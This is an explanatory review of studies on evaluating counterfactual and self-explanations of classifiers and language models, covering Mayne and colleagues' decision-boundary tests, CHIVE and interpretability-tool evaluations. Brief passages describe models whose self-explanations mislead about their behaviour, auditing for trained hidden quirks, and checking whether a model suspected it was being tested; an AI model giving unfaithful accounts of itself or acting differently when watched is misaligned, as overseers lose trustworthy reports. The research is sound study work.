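Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, built a test of this kind. They asked seven language models to classify small records and then to explain each answer with a counterfactual. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. There were three tasks:

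- **Income:** does a person of a given age and education earn more than $50,000 a year? (1,920 possible inputs)
- **House prices:** is a house with a given area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors worth more than $1.5 million? (1,600 inputs)
- **Heart disease:** does a patient of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have the disease? (1,936 inputs)

Mayne and colleagues had each model classify every possible input. They could then look up in its answers whether a counterfactual was valid and which valid one was nearest. The answers did not have to be accurate, because the counterfactuals were about the model's own answers.

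They measured the size of a change with *Gower's distance*, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results over all features. For example, areas range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so shrinking a house by 500 square feet changes one feature by 500/9,500, or 0.053. If the other three features stay the same, the average over all four is 0.013. The largest possible distance is 1.

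One prompt asked the model to revise the input so that its answer would change. The other asked for the smallest such revision, explained Gower's distance and told the model to place the revised input just across its own decision boundary, where its answer switches. The table gives averages over the seven models, with excess distance calculated only for valid counterfactuals.

| Task | Valid, free prompt | Valid, minimal prompt | Excess, free prompt | Excess, minimal prompt |
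|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

With the free prompt, the models changed the inputs far more than necessary. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but they overshot the nearest valid input by an average of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. o3 would give that house a high price, but the example provides almost no information about where o3's answer switches.

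With the minimal prompt, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, average validity fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. The low excess distances in the last column are less impressive than they look, because a small edit changes the answer only if the input was already close to the boundary. Across all models and tasks, the models found an exact minimum 2.89% of the time with the free prompt and 14.9% with the minimal one. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

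Mayne and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the distance measure, the prompt wording or the sampling. They tried three other distances with Llama 3.3 70B, including the L1 distance scaled by median absolute deviation. The model's counterfactuals were always valid with the free prompt, but only 12% to 15% were valid with the minimal one. (The paper labels these as house-price results, but the figures for Gower's distance match its income results.) None of the twenty rewordings of each prompt produced counterfactuals that were both reliably valid and close to minimal, and more random sampling from the models made little difference.

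They also looked for the cause of the failures. Llama's income predictions barely changed across 50 rewordings of the question, except close to the decision boundary, so the boundary was not unstable enough to make the task impossible. Of Llama's invalid counterfactuals, 91.4% stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings. Difficulty with the distance formula could explain some failures by the weaker models, which picked the nearest of four houses 58% to 72% of the time, but not those of o3 and the DeepSeek models, which were right at least 98% of the time.

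The most likely cause is that the models do not predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues found no attempt to do so in 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning on house prices. The model instead reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan that included predicting its own answer for at least five candidates. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and its predictions were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training rewards models for knowledge of the outside world but never for predicting what they would answer in another conversation.

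*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes to supply this missing reward. It trains models to recognise which changes reverse their decisions, then rewards them for mentioning the factors that reverse a decision and omitting the rest. For tasks as small as Mayne and colleagues', a simpler solution is to run the model on every input and look up the nearest counterfactual.

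### Tests on other tasks and newer models

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with text. The researchers asked ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters to reverse their own labels by making minimal edits to film reviews and to sentences from a test of logical inference. Each doubling in model size raised validity by about 12 percentage points. The largest model in each of the two families reached 82% to 94% validity with the basic prompt.

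Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but all their models were fairly large. The tasks also differ, because reversing a review often means replacing a word such as "dull", which requires little self-knowledge, while the area at which a model starts to call a house expensive is specific to that model. Kalyvas and colleagues also did not calculate the smallest change that would alter each classification, so their models may have changed the inputs much more than necessary.

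One prompt asked the model to list the words that had caused its label and then change only those. The resulting edits were usually smaller and overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked as important, but they were not consistently more valid. A counterfactual can therefore look more sensible without being more accurate.

Results were much worse on medical questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of clinical cases, classed only 228 of 900 counterfactuals from six models (25.3%) as valid. It counts a change that is too broad as invalid, while other studies treat that as a separate fault. More than half of the invalid counterfactuals did not change the clinical decision.

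Arunkumar V's study tested some of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model read the rules and a refused application, then explained the refusal. The explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the decision. Most of the applications had several separate reasons for refusal. The five frontier models passed 92% to 99% of the time overall, but averaged 84% when there were four or more reasons. Letting four open models reason at length raised their pass rates from 40–77% to 89–99%, whereas Mayne and colleagues had found no benefit from reasoning.

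The rules were in the prompt, so these results don't show that newer models can predict their own behaviour. When Arunkumar V removed the rules, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 97% to 58%. The test is also lenient, because it accepts an explanation if any new values for the cited facts would work, even values the model never suggested. When three smaller models were asked to tell applicants exactly what to change, their advice worked as written only 17% to 21% of the time.

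When another language model checks the explanations, the result depends heavily on the question it is asked. Three models asked whether the stated reasons were correct gave high ratings to 84% to 89% of explanations, and these ratings barely separated explanations that passed the exact test from those that failed. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna, one of the three, rated a passing explanation above a failing one about 97% of the time. One of the other two models was much less reliable on this question, and only the exact test could show which model to trust.

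### Realistic inputs

A counterfactual can be valid and close to the original input but unlike anything in the real world. Its plausibility is how likely it is under the distribution of real inputs. Since that distribution is rarely known, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, estimate plausibility with a ratio of distances. They find the real, correctly accepted applicant nearest to the counterfactual and measure the distance between them. They then divide it by the distance from that applicant to the nearest other correctly accepted applicant. A ratio above 1 marks the counterfactual as an outlier. For example, if the first distance is 2 units and the second is 1, the ratio is 2.

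A low ratio suggests that the classifier was trained on similar inputs and that the change describes a possible person. But copying an accepted applicant's entire form gives the best possible ratio, 0, even though it explains nothing. A counterfactual with a high ratio can still be useful to an engineer looking for faults, who may care most about strange inputs that the classifier handles badly.

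### Fidelity to the decision boundary

When an explanation describes the classifier with an equation, a test is needed to check whether the equation puts the decision boundary in the right place. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, built such a test into their method, CLEAR. They change one feature at a time until the classifier's label changes, then use CLEAR's equation to predict how large that change should be. The *fidelity error* is the difference between the actual and predicted changes. For one patient in the diabetes data, the classifier's label changed when glucose fell by 0.557 on a standardised scale, while the equation predicted a fall of 0.512, giving a fidelity error of 0.045.

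An equation can fit well on average and still be wrong about the boundary where the label changes, because most of the nearby points can be easy to fit. In one experiment on income data, CLEAR's equations accounted for 97% of the variation in the classifier's scores near each input and gave the right label 98% of the time, but only 59% of the predicted changes were within 0.25 of the true ones.

White and d'Avila Garcez compared CLEAR with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear equation to a classifier's behaviour around an input. On five datasets, 39% to 80% of CLEAR's predicted changes were within 0.25, compared with 12% to 30% of LIME's, though LIME was not designed to predict counterfactuals. Adding the true boundary points to the data CLEAR learned from raised its range to between 55% and 99.8%, but the test used the same points, so this improvement is partly circular. The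 test also covers only changes to one feature at a time, so an equation with a perfect score could still be wrong about a rise in salary combined with a new job.

### Deletion tests

A mask that highlights the important parts of an image needs a different test. A *deletion test* removes the highlighted pixels in order of importance, for example by turning them grey, and records the classifier's score at each step. A steep fall in the score is evidence for the mask. The reverse test keeps only the most important parts and measures how well they preserve the score, as Kolek and colleagues did with wavelets.

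The main objection to deletion tests is that the classifier never saw photographs with grey holes during training. Suppose that deleting a bird's head lowers the score for "bird" from 0.9 to 0.2. The classifier may have relied on the head, or the hole itself may have lowered the score. If a hole of the same size in the sky lowers the score to 0.3, most of the fall is probably not due to the loss of the head. The intricate masks that fooled Fong and Vedaldi's network are an extreme case of this effect.

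One reply is to delete the highlighted pixels from every training image, train a new classifier on the results and measure its accuracy on test images with the same deletions. The new classifier has seen such holes in training, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels contained information that the rest of the image lacked. But this tests the new classifier rather than the original. Suppose a loan classifier uses only monthly income, on a form that also gives annual income. If we delete monthly income and retrain, the new classifier can use annual income and be just as accurate, so the test would miss the original's reliance on monthly income. The new classifier can also learn from the shapes of the holes, for example by identifying a bird from a bird-shaped hole.

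Another response is to fill the deleted region with realistic content from a generative model, which keeps the original classifier and avoids grey patches. However, the generative model may put back what we deleted, which is why Kolek and colleagues used noise instead. Infilling is still better than retraining for auditing an existing classifier, because retraining gives information about the data instead. Trying several kinds of filling shows how much the result depends on the generator.

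Tests of written explanations have similar problems. One test inserts a random word into a language model's input. If the model's answer changes but its explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation fails. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* that a model can pass every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. They instead measure the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, so mentioning every word earns no credit. Across 62 models, larger ones tended to score higher.

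Random insertions also produce odd sentences, so Siegel and colleagues kept only the 5% that another model rated most natural. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) avoids artificial edits by comparing each input with real examples from the same dataset that differ in only a few features. This keeps the inputs realistic, but the method can only test changes that occur in the data.

### Stability and manipulation

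Two applicants with almost identical forms should usually get similar explanations. To measure this, *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) changes an input slightly, finds a new counterfactual and calculates the expected distance between the old and new counterfactuals. A small distance shows that the explanation does not depend on trivial details. It does not show that the explanation is useful, because a method that gave every applicant the same impractical advice would also be perfectly stable.

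Slack and colleagues showed that the owner of a classifier can exploit instability to hide discrimination. They trained neural networks on credit data and on data about crime in US communities. The networks appeared to treat two groups equally, because the average distance to a counterfactual was similar for both. But adding a small, fixed change δ to the forms of the favoured group made the search find much closer counterfactuals. In one illustration, δ changed a man's age by half a year.

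The trick relies on gradient search, which can stop at a local minimum. Training shaped the classifier's scores so that a search from the original form ended far away, while a search from the slightly altered form ended nearby. On the crime data, counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method were on average 35.7 away for majority-Black communities and 35.3 away for others. When Slack and colleagues added δ for the other communities, the average distance for those communities fell to 1.8, a factor of about 20. The classifier was almost as accurate as an ordinary one, at 80.9% compared with 81.2%. For the other methods and the credit data, the distance fell by a factor of about 2 to 4.5.

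The hidden counterfactuals would pass most of the tests above, since they were valid and, on the crime data, more plausible than the ones the ordinary search found. But measuring excess distance would reveal the manipulation. Slack and colleagues measured the distance of 1.8 from the *original* forms, so there was a much closer counterfactual that the search had missed. An auditor would have found it with a method that guarantees the nearest counterfactual.

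Without such a guarantee, an auditor can start the search from a slightly randomised version of the form. On the crime data, this reduced the advantage δ gave from a factor of 20 to a factor of 1.2, although the manipulated classifier was also less accurate, at 75%. Searching over fewer features and requiring a smaller classifier also helped. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) suggests reporting several different counterfactuals, so that the explanation depends less on where a single search ends.

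A company can also mislead with an ordinary classifier and a sound search, by choosing which valid counterfactual to show. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues studied whether an auditor could detect this in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). In their experiments, distance, plausibility and the number of changed features often varied more between ordinary explanations than between ordinary and cherry-picked ones. Even an auditor who knew the whole procedure could struggle to tell them apart. A bank that always reported ownership and never gender would be hard to catch from its explanations alone, so the auditor needs to run the classifier and look for the counterfactuals the bank left out.

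### When the classifier changes

A counterfactual that is valid in January may be invalid by June if the bank has retrained its classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) calls a counterfactual *robust* to a change of classifier if the old and new classifiers give it the same label. No counterfactual is robust to every possible change, so the paper considers a distribution of new classifiers that differ in, for example, their training data or random starting values.

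The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) separates this problem from three others. An explanation may depend on which of several equally accurate classifiers a company uses. It may fail if someone carries out the change imprecisely, for example by saving slightly less than advised. It may also vary between similar inputs, the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited.

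Researchers have since developed methods with guarantees for some of these cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes several, including counterfactuals for random forests that have a known probability of surviving retraining, and whole regions of counterfactuals that stay valid under small changes. But each guarantee covers only the kind of change it was designed for. In the benchmark *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026), a method whose counterfactuals stayed valid under small changes to a network's parameters could still have most of them fail when the network was retrained. Methods whose counterfactuals survived retraining usually required people to make larger changes.

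Robustness to changes in the classifier conflicts with minimality. The smallest valid change puts an applicant just across the decision boundary, where a slight shift in the boundary can make the change insufficient. Someone who will spend a year saving to qualify for a loan should prefer a larger change with a safety margin. An explanation of a decision the bank has already made doesn't need that margin, because the smallest change is still correct for the classifier that made the decision.

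## Predicting new behaviour and helping people

An explanation can pass every test against the classifier and still leave its reader unable to predict the next decision. Suppose the employed woman without property learns that the bank would have accepted her if she had been male. This explanation is valid, and no smaller change would have reversed the decision. But her unemployed brother might wrongly conclude from it that the bank will accept him. *Counterfactual simulatability* measures how well an explanation of one output lets someone predict the model's outputs on related, changed inputs.

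### Precision and generality

The idea is older, but Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply it to free-form explanations written by language models. In their example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to also answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

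To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues have a language model write related questions and keep those for which the explanation implies an answer. *Precision* is the share of these questions on which the implied answer matches the answer given by the model being explained. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions, so an explanation scores higher if it applies to more varied cases. For example, "Humans do not eat meat" implies answers to more varied questions than "Muslims do not eat pork".

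Using an explanation to predict a classifier's output on new inputs is a harder test than validity, which concerns only the changed input that the explanation describes. The explanation has to convey something that also holds for other inputs. A one-pixel attack is a valid counterfactual for one photograph, but knowing about it rarely helps anyone predict the label of the next one.

GPT-4 failed the test on a question about whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, human readers' inferences matched the model's answers about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. To check the method, Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

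Precision has no baseline, since a reader might have predicted the answers equally well without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore compares a predictor's accuracy with and without it:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation's gain is the share of prediction errors it removes, so raising accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of inputs, mostly rows from tables of medical or business data, models' explanations of their own answers had gains of 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors, themselves language models, to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

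### CHIVE

Those inputs came from standard datasets. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted explanations of behaviour that nobody had planned. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. For the main tests there were 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
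2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single answer, which stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
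4. **Verify.** A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The main tests used only investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10.

In one investigation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent tried several edits.

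| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| none | 87% |
| rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| rename them to range and offset | 20% |
| rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| add a comment on what the two numbers do | 73% |

The variable names caused Gemma's error. Renaming the two variables is a short intervention that almost removes the error, and the fifth row rules out the rest of the script as the cause. Together, the edits also support the generalisation that Gemma makes the mistake more often when the names suggest limits more strongly, which no single counterfactual could support.

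Because the model's answers vary, an edit changes how often a behaviour occurs rather than reversing a label. Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that an edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims in between. They did not treat the agent's written explanations as correct, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. After they removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results they could not reproduce, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

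### Three tools that did not improve predictions

These claims made it possible to test tools that read a network's activations. A predictor, itself a language model, saw the conversation and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
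- A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in ordinary sentences.
- A *sparse autoencoder* lists the dictionary entries active at a given word, each with a label.

The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
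|---|---|---|---|
| transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues found the same result for a second model under study, Qwen3-8B. They also found it when they allowed more calls or had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings.

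The predictors did use what they read. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. More than 80% of these changes were towards "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main reason is that the tools' outputs describe the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never how the feature affects the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated this causal link for three of the 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by just 0.001.

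In one failure, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. When asked what goals streamers set, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the correct answer.

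The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked an auditor to find it. Such training tends to leave traces in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is in the prompt, among many other possible causes.

### How far the result extends

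Anyone who can run the model can check CHIVE's claims directly, so nobody needs a tool to predict them. Karvonen and colleagues call the test a proxy for cases that can't be checked this way. At Anthropic, for example, researchers use these tools to investigate whether a model suspected that it was being tested. Such behaviour is often more sophisticated than a coding mistake, and its causes may be easier to find in the activations. One of the researchers adds, in a comment under a forum version of the work, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that they had most hope for the tools in these cases, because a realistic prompt edit can be almost impossible to write.

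The test also excluded edits to activations because these come close to running the experiment itself, so its results are not evidence against interventions on internal states. Some claims may also be unpredictable without running the edit, so nobody knows how much better predictions could have been than those made from the transcript alone.

Another defence is that the tools are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, each model named the published cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are a small sample, but they suggest that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than coming up with them.

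The null result is convincing for the task tested, because it held across two models under study and three predictors. The activations may still contain the causal information, and better tools might extract it. But a description from one of these tools is, on its own, weak evidence that a model acted *because* of something. An experiment that changes the supposed cause would give much stronger evidence.

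### Training models to predict their own behaviour

CHIVE's experiments can also provide a reward for models that predict their own answers, which Mayne and colleagues found missing from standard training. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000. Given one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, each model learned to predict whether the edit would change what it had done.

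They then tested the models on a task absent from the training data. Each prompt contained a hint, either a user's opinion about who had behaved badly in a dispute or a cue such as a professor's supposed answer to an exam question. The model had to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer. The table shows how often it predicted a change, first when removal would change the answer and then when it would not.

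| Model | Predictor | Opinion hints | Exam hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | itself, untrained | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | itself, trained | 82% / 9% | 83% / 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | Opus 4.8 | 67% / 12% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | itself, untrained | 0% / 0% | 19% / 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | itself, trained | 11% / 0% | 45% / 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Opus 4.8 | 32% / 3% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always said yes and the large one almost always said no. There were equal numbers of both kinds of case, so the small model's accuracy on opinion hints started at 50%, and training raised it to just over 86%. After training, the large model still missed most of the hints that had swayed it, although its underlying ranking of cases was better than its yes-or-no answers suggest. Both models also improved on new CHIVE investigations, including some from a different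 source of conversations, and came within 0.03 of Opus's AUROC there.

This improvement need not involve inner knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* suggests that inner knowledge does help, because a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the question remains open.

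Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. On new investigations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently named specific edits that often would not have worked. An auditor can learn more by asking such a model about a particular edit than by asking it why it did something.

### Intervention scoring

CHIVE's edits are written in words, so a reader can see what each one changes. An edit to an activation needs a description of its effect, such as "makes the model write about Asia", and that description may be wrong. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) proposes *intervention scoring* to measure how well the effect supports the description.

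They let a language model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once while strengthening one entry of a sparse autoencoder. A second model, the scorer, reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the description z. The score is

S = E[log₂ P(z | altered text) − log₂ P(z | normal text)],

where E is the average over prompts and continuations. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits. If the scorer gives "Asia" a probability of 1/1,024 after the normal text and 1/64 after the altered text, stating the description takes 10 bits in the first case and 6 in the second. The intervention has saved 4 bits, which is evidence that "Asia" describes its effect. A wrong description would become no more probable and would score about zero.

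A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat a single word, which is very easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how much they change the model's next-word probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

A test of the method on Gemma 2 9B used 10 prompts to write each description and 30 others to score it. Entries in a trained autoencoder scored higher than those in a random one, and correct descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. Some entries that were hard to describe by the text that activates them were easy to describe by their effects. One such entry makes the model write words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple pattern.

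The score does not penalise long descriptions. If an unnecessary word is equally improbable after both texts, it adds the same number of bits to each and these cancel, so a padded description can score as well as a concise one. Paulo and colleagues believe that shorter descriptions are generally more useful and plan to take length into account. The scorer also reads the altered text before judging the description, so it only needs to recognise an effect, not predict one. A description could therefore score well and still do little to help a reader predict what the intervention would do to a new prompt.

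### People are not language models

Language models did most of the predicting in the studies so far, partly because people are slower and more expensive. Hong and Roth (2026) compared people with language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They showed 28 volunteers a question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer a changed question. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

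The explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth warn that the study is too small to measure slight effects reliably. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. They could also mislead, as when one volunteer read that delivering mail is less dangerous than some other jobs and took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

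Language models given the same kind of task improved much more, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of that gain may come from guessing more often, since the models could decline to answer. On the questions that people also answered, the language model agreed with them only about 60% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. An explanation that helps a language model predict another model may therefore not help a person much.

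### Closest or plausible changes

People may learn more from acting on counterfactuals than from reading them. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), people ran an imaginary zoo for aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model determined whether the pack grew or shrank. After every second round, players saw choices that would have worked better. One group saw the closest better choice, and the other saw a plausible one, meaning one from the model's training data.

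Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible examples to teach more. They recruited 100 people, assigned them to groups at random and analysed the 74 who passed their attention checks, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group did better only in the last two rounds, when its packs were larger by 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. The difference over the whole game was not statistically significant.

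The result counts against the assumption that realistic examples are always easier to learn from. It is weaker evidence about loans, because nobody has prior beliefs about what aliens eat, and a realistic example is most useful to someone who can tell it is realistic. Another limitation is that the model was a small decision tree. For a large neural network, the closest change may be an adversarial perturbation, which would teach a player very little.

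### Points and intervals

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested ordinary counterfactuals against ones that give a range. An ordinary one names a single changed house for which the model would predict a lower price, while an interval counterfactual gives a lower and an upper limit for each feature. They randomly assigned 236 people to see one of these, a list of how much each feature mattered, or no explanation. Everyone then did three tasks:

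1. Estimate the true price of 20 houses, with the model's prediction and any explanation in view.
2. Estimate the true price of 20 more houses and guess what the model would predict, seeing the prediction and explanation only afterwards.
3. Choose, for 30 houses, whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate.

In the first task, people who saw intervals made errors that were 0.16 smaller on a standardised scale than those of people without explanations. Single counterfactuals reduced errors by 0.12 and feature lists by 0.10, but neither effect was statistically significant. In the third task, people who had seen intervals chose the model significantly more often than those without explanations, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

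In the first task, intervals beat having no explanation but did not differ significantly from the other explanations, which is weaker evidence than Röber and colleagues need to conclude that intervals are clearly superior. People may have made better estimates in that task only because they relied more on a prediction they could already see. The second task matters most here because it asks people to predict the model, and no kind of explanation helped significantly with it.

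### Do shorter explanations help?

None of these experiments changed only the length of an explanation, so they don't directly show whether length matters. Kuhl and colleagues' closest changes were smaller than their plausible ones, but the two kinds also differed in where they came from. Intervals are longer than single counterfactuals because they give two limits for each feature, and there is no sign that the extra length hurt.

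People tend to prefer small changes, though not overwhelmingly. A pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) compared counterfactuals that took the importance of each feature into account with two simpler kinds. Of the participants, 63% preferred counterfactuals chosen for closeness, and 69% preferred those chosen for changing few features. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) warns that a close counterfactual with few changes can still be confusing or omit something that matters to the user.

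Leaving out a condition can mislead people. A conjunctive counterfactual for the refused woman would add that she must still be employed, which would have stopped her unemployed brother from drawing the wrong conclusion. A few extra words are worthwhile if they clarify when the explanation applies. A fair experiment would compare both versions with a third, padded with irrelevant detail to match the longer one, by asking people to predict the bank's decisions on new forms.

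### Being satisfied and being right

Many studies ask people what they think of an explanation instead of testing what they can do with it. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Such ratings matter because people may ignore an explanation they cannot follow. But someone can find an explanation clear and satisfying and still wrongly predict the classifier's output.

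When researchers have measured both what people think of explanations and how much the explanations help them, the two have often differed. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how plausible the models' explanations were, judging by factual correctness and logic. The correlation between these ratings and precision was 0.01, although different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.39, so the ratings were not just noise. Training a model to write explanations people like might therefore make people no better at predicting the model. In the alien zoo, both groups found the feedback about equally helpful, at 3.7 and 3.6 out of 5, even though one ended with larger packs. That group was also no better at naming the plants that mattered, so asking people what they have learned can miss a real improvement, as well as suggest a false one.
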